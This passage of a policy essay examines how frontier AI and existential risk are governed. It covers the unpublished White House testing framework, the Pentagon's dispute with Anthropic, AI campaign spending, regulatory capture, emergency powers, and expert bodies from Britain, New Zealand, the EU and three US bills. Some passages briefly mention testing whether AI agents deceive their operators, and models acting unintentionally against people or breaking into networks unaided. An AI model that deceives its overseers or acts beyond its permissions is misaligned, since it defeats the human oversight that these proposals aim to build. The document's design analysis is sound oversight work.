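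A company waiting for approval has good reason to give officials what they want. If a new model would earn $20 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost $600 million, so the company would gain by accepting any demand that costs less, whether or not it concerns safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could start with concessions that serve the public and go on to restrict speech. Conner imagines a White House that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that officials have used the testing framework in this way.

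### An unpublished framework

Outsiders would struggle to detect such an abuse, because they have not seen the rules. The order told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered", using a classified test of hacking ability. The framework for sharing those models with the government is not classified, but the White House has kept it private. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered.

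According to leaked details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single agency is responsible for it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, while the White House left most smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. Some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations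 from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. A month later, two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

The Commerce Department's testing centre also became harder to observe. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a June report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the administration might change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry.

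The administration describes the arrangement as cooperation. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) cites a White House official who said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified, and that it was consulting many more companies than the three that had seen the draft. According to an official cited by Reuters, problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, says the order standardises the practice, which companies had already begun, of giving trusted security teams a model before the public got it. Others told the Associated Press that working nearer the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

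These explanations are reasonable for part of what happened. Publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers, and ministers and presidents can easily ignore a testing unit that is far from their decisions. But neither justifies hiding who reviews a model or what happens to a company that declines review. A tester who answers to the officials approving a release also has some reason to reach the result those officials want. There is no public evidence that any result was altered, but outsiders could not tell without regular reports.

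The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that if participation is really voluntary, major developers may decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. But if developers cannot in practice refuse, the president is exercising a licensing power that Congress never granted.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had particular reason to doubt that a company could safely refuse. Earlier in 2026 it had asked the Defense Department for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Congress had written the laws behind that label mainly to keep out products that an adversary could sabotage. OpenAI signed a contract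 for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, and Conner is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

The department made the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

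The government's argument has some merit, since an army cannot rely on software that its maker might alter during a war. But every AI developer can influence its own models, so officials could use the same reasoning to designate any of them, and the one they chose had publicly disagreed with them. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different statutes, but a company can prove retaliation in one court and remain excluded under another law.

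### What campaign money buys

The AI industry prepared for the 2026 elections by copying the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto-funded super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, spent more than $130 million. About $40 million of this went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, chairman of the Senate banking committee, who lost. The following year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the crypto industry wanted.

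Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set aside another $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. One of Public First Action's founders is Brad Carson, whose advocacy group had supported the US testing institute.

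Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its allies' advertisements attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and hardly mentioned AI, presumably because opposing safety rules is unpopular. Before anyone had voted, other legislators could see that sponsoring a similar bill would probably make them targets too.

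Spending in the early primaries had mixed results. In Illinois in March, a group tied to Leading the Future spent more than $1 million each on Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a group funded by Public First Action spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a challenge. The wins are weak evidence that the money helped, because groups tend to back candidates who would probably win anyway.

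Most studies have found little evidence that campaign contributions change how legislators vote. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress, and in roughly three-quarters of the cases contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected one. Money seems to have more influence earlier in the process. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in 1990 that contributions were associated with more committee work by members who already agreed with the donor. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Offices were more than three times as likely to offer a meeting with a member or senior aide when the request described the visitors as donors as when it described them as constituents.

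This pattern is bad for little-noticed subjects such as biosecurity. If a committee chairman never schedules a hearing, there is no vote for researchers to count or voters to punish. The pattern also applies to safety groups, whose donors can buy attention for their own priorities as easily as a company can. Anthropic donates to the safety side and would itself be subject to the resulting laws, so its rivals have some reason to ask whether it prefers rules that suit its own products.

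### How experts come to share an industry's view

Alesina and Tabellini expected career officials, who work to impress peers and future employers, to resist small interest groups better than politicians do. But if an official's future employers are the companies she regulates, wanting to impress them may make her lenient.

The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, found that those who later joined law firms defending companies had on the whole been tougher while in government, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. A ban on moving between government and industry would also make it harder for governments to recruit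 AI experts, because technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, according to CNAS (2025), a security think tank.

Officials can favour an industry without expecting anything in return. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Regulators who studied with people in the industry, admire them and meet them every week tend to find their arguments persuasive. The same effect might lead a testing body that recruits mainly from groups worried about extinction to give too much weight to an alarming result.

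The third route is dependence on a company's own information, and the Boeing 737 MAX is probably the best-documented case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply, and made it much more powerful late in development. The FAA officials who agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual did not know about this change.

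After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had a clear mandate, decades of experience and frequent feedback from accidents, which a regulator of existential risk would lack.

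### Controls from administrative law

Courts and legislatures have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from American administrative law for delegating governance decisions to AI systems, but the lessons also apply to human officials. The most useful is that procedure can partly make up for a supervisor's ignorance. For example, a judge who cannot tell whether a virus experiment is safe can still check whether the regulator considered the evidence.

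A legislature supervises an agency first by deciding which powers to grant it. Under the American Constitution, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, though courts have seldom enforced this strictly. They have been stricter about questions of great economic or political importance, on which they expect Congress to grant power explicitly. If Congress only directed an agency to "manage the risks of AI", courts might therefore reject a licensing system. They would be more likely to uphold one if the statute specified the power to refuse a licence and the grounds for refusal. Caputo suggests that people should largely keep control of some decisions, such as setting critical risk thresholds.

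Agencies must also give the real reasons for their actions. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. A similar duty would make it harder to block an AI model for political reasons while citing security.

Judges check those reasons through what American lawyers call hard-look review, asking whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and explained how it reached its decision. Since 2024 they have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. But these controls work best on formal decisions. The order on AI testing, as published in the Federal Register, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and the main export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review. A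 company that gives in to informal pressure, such as a telephone call from an official, has no formal decision to challenge. It could still bring a constitutional claim, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But it would have to prove the coercion while waiting for approval of its next model.

Publication helps people outside government notice problems. Caputo points out that the people affected by a proposed rule can comment on the draft, and that they often know things the agency does not. For example, if the White House had shown small developers the framework, they could have said that they did not know whether their open models were eligible for review. Comments can favour well-funded companies, which write more of them, but at least everyone can read what those companies asked for.

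The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had long hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some plants instead received a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. Under the September 2026 accord with the White House, AI companies will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment. Auditors inside the executive risk being dismissed by the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct within federal agencies.

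Legislative committees can investigate informal pressure that courts cannot, because they can ask questions without a formal decision to review. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to oversee the technology so that it can be "seen and questioned". Members of the minority party can write letters, but the majority generally controls subpoenas, so hearings are least likely when the president's party runs Congress. Even a committee with full access may be too friendly to the agency or industry it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was.

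### Emergencies and secrecy

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, warns that governments respond to threats with a "stomp reflex", taking emergency powers that they then abuse or keep. Existential risk makes this temptation unusually strong, because the stakes seem to justify almost anything. With eight billion people alive, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. An official could defend mass surveillance or censorship on that basis, and nobody could check the estimate. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe as philosophers define the term, so emergency powers can add to the danger they are supposed to reduce.

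Some evidence supports the warning. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Countries already in trouble declare more emergencies, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They had not expected this and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

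Emergency powers can also be hard to end. A 1976 American statute let Congress end a national emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court invalidated such votes in 1983, and since then Congress has had to pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end an emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that another emergency statute did not authorise his tariffs, but by then importers had been paying them for about a year.

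The reply to Kemp is that some dangers leave no time for public debate. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, announcing the flaws before engineers repair them would help criminals. If someone is about to publish instructions for making a pandemic virus, a regulator that must first take comments for 60 days would act too late. Conner, a severe critic of the administration, accepts this. He thinks its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model.

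Kemp and his critics can both be right if governments keep secret only what an attacker could use. Governments can withhold test questions, software flaws and pathogen designs while still publishing who is responsible for a decision, the grounds for it and how to appeal. The White House classified its hacking tests but not its framework, so it evidently judged that most of the framework could safely be public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the question of who may use these models has quietly moved from open politics into national security. As a result, people outside government have to trust officials about both the danger and the remedy.

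A time limit would deal with part of the problem. Conner proposes compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override for any restriction on a model. But the restriction would stay in place if Congress did nothing or the president vetoed the override. It would be safer for the restriction to end automatically unless legislators voted to continue it. Under South Africa's constitution, for example, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of the members.

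Frightened legislators may vote for every extension of emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. By the time the emergency ended two years later, parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law.

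## Laws that set up expert bodies: the combined designs

Legislators are more likely to set sensible limits on emergency powers before an emergency than during one, and they can do so in the statute that sets up a regulator. The same statute can give each venue the work it does best. In the most common arrangement, the legislature sets the goal, powers, budget and reporting duties. Experts measure the hazard and recommend responses, and an agency makes and enforces the rules.

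In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines and aircraft makers, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes. In 1974 Congress separated the board from the transport department so that investigators could criticise regulators freely. The board cannot order changes, but the department has to answer its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. This system depends on having crashes to investigate, whereas a body concerned with existential risk has to find the danger beforehand. Legislators have tried several ways of organising such a body.

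### An adviser that reports to Parliament

Britain's Climate Change Act passed the House of Commons in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. It required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050. It also created the Climate Change Committee, a small group of scientists, economists and other specialists.

The committee's main job is to recommend carbon budgets. Each budget caps the country's emissions over five years, and ministers have to set it about 12 years before the period begins. A minister who proposes a different figure from the committee's must publish the reasons. Both Houses of Parliament then vote on the proposal. Every summer the committee reports to Parliament on progress, and the government has until mid-October to reply.

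The committee therefore estimates what is needed, ministers choose the policies, and Parliament can reject a budget. Campaign groups have also sued the government, and in 2022 and again in 2024 the High Court ruled that its plans for meeting its carbon budgets did not satisfy the Act.

In a 2021 paper, Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan examined the committee's influence on Parliament by tracing references to it in parliamentary debates and looking at how members used them. Members from across the parties cited the committee as a trusted source, often to press ministers for stronger policies. In a companion study, the same researchers interviewed 33 people from government, Parliament, business and campaign groups, most of whom thought the Act had made climate policy more consistent.

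A citation in a debate is weak evidence that the committee changed a decision, because members who already wanted stronger policies had the most reason to quote it. Emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, but the decline of coal power and heavy industry would have caused some of that drop anyway. Still, the study shows that legislators with no training in climate science will use expert work if they receive it regularly and can understand it.

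Ministers accepted the committee's recommended level for each of the first six budgets. That was fairly easy, since a budget set 12 years ahead mostly binds their successors. Policies to meet the budgets were harder to agree on, and in July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts needed by 2030. Ministers can also neglect the committee, which had only an interim chair for about two years from mid-2023.

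Both main parties supported the Act for more than a decade. In 2019 a Conservative government followed the committee's advice and raised the 2050 target to net zero. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, blamed the Act for high energy costs and promised to repeal it. Repeal would remove the committee's legal basis along with the targets. Theresa May, the former prime minister whose government had adopted net zero, called the promise a catastrophic mistake. But a party with a Commons majority could repeal the Act, because the House of Lords can only delay a bill.

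A similar committee for existential risk would have no annual emissions figure to judge ministers by. It might also face little opposition until its advice on pathogens or AI cost somebody money. The Climate Change Committee lost Conservative support as climate policy began to affect what people paid for cars and heating.

### An officer of parliament in New Zealand

In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) proposed a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks in New Zealand. They thought the existing arrangements were secretive and covered mainly familiar dangers. The government's register of national risks reportedly listed 42 risks, but the public could not see it. A 2019 national disaster strategy focused on hazards such as earthquakes and did not mention global catastrophic or existential risks. The country's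 pandemic planners had prepared for influenza and had not considered closing the border, which proved to be one of the most effective measures against Covid-19.

Boyd and Wilson wanted a body that would look ahead, consider all the extreme risks together and coordinate departments. It would stay out of party politics, publish its work, adapt to new knowledge and answer for its results. Its tasks would include searching for dangers that other parts of government neglect, testing emergency plans against events worse than any in the past, and examining irreversible government decisions. It would also consult the public on how much risk is acceptable and publish reports looking at least 50 years ahead.

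They would have the body rank risks by the harm that action could be expected to prevent each year. For example, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing all five million New Zealanders amounts to an average of 500 deaths a year, and a 1 in 500 yearly chance of an earthquake that kills 2,000 people amounts to four. Reducing the first risk by 1 per cent would save an average of five lives a year, while halving earthquake deaths would save two. The order would reverse if the 1 in 10,000 guess were ten times too high, so the commissioner would have to publish the guesses as well as the ranking.

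Boyd and Wilson compared eight places to put this work.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, close to the top | Secretive, and open to political use |
| Parliamentary commissioner | Independent, with wide powers and a clear duty | Ministers can ignore the advice |
| Select committee of Parliament | Likely to last, and can hold inquiries | Political; Parliament has made too little use of experts |
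| Separate commission | Independent advice under a legal mandate | Too far from the centre of government |
| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialists who can serve every ministry | Priorities change with the adviser or government |
| Ministry for the Future | Most expertise in one place | Officials may soften advice to suit the minister |
| Auditor-General | Apolitical, reports to Parliament | Risk would be one task among many |
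| Futures advisers in every ministry | Uses existing knowledge | Familiar problems crowd out new ones |

The chosen design is a commissioner who works with a select committee and has funding guaranteed by law. It is modelled on New Zealand's environment commissioner, who can investigate public bodies and report to Parliament, and cannot be dismissed by ministers. An extreme-risks commissioner of this kind could embarrass ministers but would have no power to overrule them.

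The comparison is a little unfair to the other options, because Boyd and Wilson judged existing bodies partly on their records but gave the commissioner credit for qualities that a well-written law could provide. Two of those qualities, independence and coordination, also conflict, since an officer who is independent of ministers is badly placed to coordinate their departments. The team in the prime minister's department can do that.

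Boyd and Wilson give two examples of how expert advice has failed in New Zealand. The law required the Public Health Advisory Committee to exist, but a government that did not support it left it powerless. A series of reports on risk ended when the chief science adviser's term finished and the government changed. A legal mandate for funding would help prevent such neglect, but New Zealand's Parliament has only one chamber, so a new majority could repeal the mandate quickly.

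### An assessment ordered by Congress

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires a report on such risks every ten years and requires officials to test their plan for a catastrophe in an exercise, but it creates no new expert body. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored the Act, which passed as part of the annual defence bill.

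The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Henry Willis and colleagues published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, nearly two years after the Act became law. It covers supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. They judged that the risk was growing from hazards that people create or make worse. They recommended more research to reduce the uncertainty, and plans that would still make sense if the uncertainty remained.

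The Act does not require the president or Congress to accept or reject the findings. In March 2025 President Trump signed an order that moved more responsibility for disaster preparation to states and towns. The order also called for a national risk register, but the register was to cover dangers to infrastructure. That June he said he wanted to phase out the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose head shares responsibility for the Act's assessment and plans.

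The ten-year interval between reports is too long for AI, though it suits volcanoes, whose behaviour will hardly change in that time. RAND's researchers finished their chapter on AI before companies released any of the models that prompted the White House to act in 2026.

The Act was useful because it gave officials a legal definition of existential risk and a reason to spend time on it. It required little, which probably helped it pass. Congress could strengthen the Act without creating an agency by requiring the president to respond to each assessment within six months and requiring yearly updates on fast-changing hazards.

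### A regulator that can adjust its rules

The European Union's AI Act gives officials far more power. The European Parliament and national ministers wrote the main duties and penalties into the Act but let the European Commission change some important details without a new law.

One such detail is which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" and therefore the strictest duties. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change this number by a delegated act, which it sends to Parliament and to the Council, where the ministers sit. Either body can block the act within three months, and can extend that deadline by three more. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes.

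Outside experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models, which a company can follow to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance in some other way. The Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafters had failed to produce an adequate code, so companies had a reason to help them finish it.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also warn the Commission that a model endangers people across the EU or should be classed as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate and require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

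This arrangement can adapt much faster than a statute that took 39 months to agree, but almost every decision passes through the Commission. It chooses the panel's members, receives their warnings and decides whether to act on them. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government opposes European regulation of American technology companies, so it may have reasons unrelated to safety for ignoring a warning. If the Commission had to publish each warning and its reply, with any dangerous details removed, Parliament and the public could notice when it ignored one.

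### Three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals for federal regulation of frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The administration already does much of this without a statute.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
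| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Introduced July 2026, since revised |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
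| How the government can stop a model | Commerce secretary blocks its release | No release without approval | Government can block a dangerous model |

The dates for SAFE and MONITOR come from their sponsors' news releases, which Targeted News Service carried. SAFE's evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. This matters because a company could use a dangerous model for its own research for months before the public saw it.

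Government testers cost taxpayers more, but the companies do not choose them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar blueprint, argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Building a new industry of private testers would take time. The paper also warns that a requirement to pass tests before release will be only as strong as the agency that runs the tests.

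If five companies each released a model every two months, the agency would have 30 to examine each year. A team that needed four weeks for each model could examine 13 a year if it worked without a break, so the agency would need at least three teams. The existing American testing centre, with its small budget and no permanent head, would find that difficult.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, includes rules meant to deal with weak private testers. A testing organisation would need a federal licence, and to get one it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to correct it. Developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.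 They could pay the auditor, but neither could otherwise have a financial interest in the other. Developers would still choose their auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment that led auditors there to report more honestly.

The July text also defined how much risk is acceptable. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, weighing the probability and size of each. A model could therefore meet this standard even if all the expected deaths came at once in a rare pandemic. Many people would reject that standard, but at least their representatives would have voted on it. The bill counted an incident as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far below a global catastrophe, so a regulator could learn from incidents that humanity would survive.

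SAFE would leave a larger choice to officials. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's testing centre could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or the resources that go into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Courts expect Congress to grant such important powers explicitly, and this draft does. But SAFE would let a regulator decide how fast the technology should advance, which is the kind of question that, under the consent argument, legislators should decide.

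SAFE would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people. The injured person could sue, so this part would not depend on a regulator's courage or staffing. It would offer little protection against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, but it would give companies a reason to prevent smaller accidents with similar causes.

The regulator would answer to the president under all three bills. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not stop the president from dismissing the regulator's head at will, but it could still require Senate confirmation. The July *FRONTIER Act* let the commerce secretary appoint the new under secretary for AI security, so a president who wanted lenient enforcement could have filled the post without a Senate vote.

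MONITOR requires approval before release, so an inactive regulator would block new models, whereas under SAFE it might let them through. Licensing protects the public better against a neglectful government, but it gives a vindictive government more opportunity to delay a critic's products. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, it could still be an improvement, because a statute can require published criteria and allow a rejected company to go to court.

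### When the duties would start

SAFE would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance would fall about 47-fold in those 18 months.

Some delay is reasonable, because the regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards before companies can meet them. But for 18 months the secretary would have the power to stop a model without the regular tests that would show when to use that power. The secretary would have to rely on company reports, voluntary testing and foreign bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. If SAFE became law in July 2027, the wait would end in January 2029, when a new president takes office and could appoint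 someone else to run the system in its first weeks.

The July *FRONTIER Act* gave the under secretary 180 days to write the main rules, which was optimistic given how long American workplace-safety standards have taken. However, the bill itself listed what a company's safety framework must contain, and it required large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor within a year, whether or not the under secretary finished the rules on time. SAFE's sponsors could also shorten the wait by writing a few simple duties into the statute to apply while officials prepare the rest.

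None of the bills is close to becoming law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control Congress, but they will probably need Republican votes in the Senate, and the president could veto what they pass. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

### Federal rules and state laws

Federal bills to regulate AI have often included preemption, which means that national law overrides state law. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The following month, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman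 of the Senate commerce committee, wanted a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to meet fifty sets of rules. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, praised the July version for replacing state standards with uniform ones. Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and SAFE and MONITOR do not override them either. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined the revised bill.

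SAFE would set a minimum that states could exceed, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards.

A federal minimum gives the public some protection against a weak or captured federal regulator. It would be especially useful during SAFE's 18-month wait, when the laws of California, New York and Illinois would still bind developers. Developers would have to duplicate some paperwork, but companies with billions of dollars in revenue can afford that. Preemption would make more sense if states began to require incompatible tests, but existing state laws on frontier AI mostly require similar things, such as safety frameworks and incident reports.

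Cantwell, the commerce committee's senior Democrat, proposed a more detailed division of labour in October. The federal measurement laboratory, NIST, would set standards. Government specialists would test models for dangers that take security knowledge to assess, such as help with biological weapons, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Independent auditors would check compliance. Cantwell left enforcement to later negotiations, though an aide said it could include civil or criminal penalties. Enforcement is often the hardest part to agree on, and without it these bodies could only report that a company had broken the rules.

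### Thresholds that officials can change

A legislature that expects its law to go out of date can let officials change the numbers in it. It matters a great deal whether officials may raise those numbers, lower them, or do both.

The July *FRONTIER Act* covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its duties applied to developers above certain levels of revenue and spending. The under secretary could raise any of these thresholds but could not lower them. The sponsors presumably wanted to protect small companies from a regulator that kept expanding its reach. But the bill also required the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower a threshold because they let smaller training runs produce the same dangerous abilities.

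The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold unless legislators object. Congress cannot copy that check exactly, because it can cancel an agency's rule only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A 1996 statute speeds up such votes, but presidents rarely agree to cancel rules that their own agencies wrote. Nearly all the successful votes have come soon after the presidency changed parties, when the new president was willing to cancel a predecessor's rules.

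An American statute therefore has to control the regulator in other ways. It could let the regulator raise or lower a threshold but require longer notice before raising it. Mistakenly including a harmless company wastes money, but leaving out a dangerous model is the worse mistake because it may be impossible to correct.

### Temporary orders

Officials can act quickly without gaining a permanent power if their orders expire. American drug law has worked this way since the 1980s. Chemists avoided the ban on fentanyl, a very strong opioid, by altering the molecule slightly. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration banned the whole family of related substances for two years. Congress then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025.

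The order gave legislators time to examine a fast-moving hazard, and they took more than seven years. Meanwhile, some scientists complained that the ban hindered research on substances that might be harmless or even useful. Slow legislation and hindered research could also be problems with AI models or pathogens, where a group of similar ones may include a few that are dangerous.

Britain relies on a quick vote instead. Its public health law lets ministers impose urgent restrictions at once, but these lapse unless both Houses approve them within 28 days, not counting recesses. Ministers put the first Covid-19 lockdown into law on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not approve it until 4 May. By then members could hardly have rejected it without causing chaos. A short deadline works better if it keeps running during a recess and legislators have to return to vote.

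SAFE's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger, along with due process. To fulfill that promise, the final text would need to specify how long an order lasts, what evidence the secretary must show and how soon a court will hear an appeal.

### Expiry dates and automatic reviews

A provision with an expiry date lapses if the legislature does nothing, so it matters which part of a law expires. Before the *FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's preemption of state laws on AI model development would last three years. Congress could renew the clause if it wrote a good federal law in that time; otherwise, the states would get their powers back without having to win a vote. The same limit on the safety duties would instead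 have helped companies that disliked them.

The EU's legislators gave the Commission the power to issue delegated acts for five years from August 2024, and that power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal suits a power that the public needs continuously, although legislators may forget that they can end it.

A required review makes someone re-examine a rule but doesn't cause the rule to expire. Under the July *FRONTIER Act*, the under secretary would have reviewed the rules on safety frameworks every year and the thresholds every two years. Since the thresholds could only rise, the threshold review could only have reduced the law's coverage or left it unchanged.

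Calendar reviews are also easy to mistime. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the July bill and praised Congress for turning the discussion draft into a bill in only seven weeks. AI companies can release several new models while a regulator waits for a yearly review.

A statute could name the events that trigger a review of the rules. For example, if an AI model broke into a defended computer network without human help, the regulator might have 30 days to tell Congress whether existing rules were still adequate. Testers would have to be able to update the list of events, because developers could learn to avoid a fixed one and nobody can foresee every danger. The legislature could require testers to publish each change, so that a regulator who removed an inconvenient trigger would have to explain why.

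## Where advocates should put their effort

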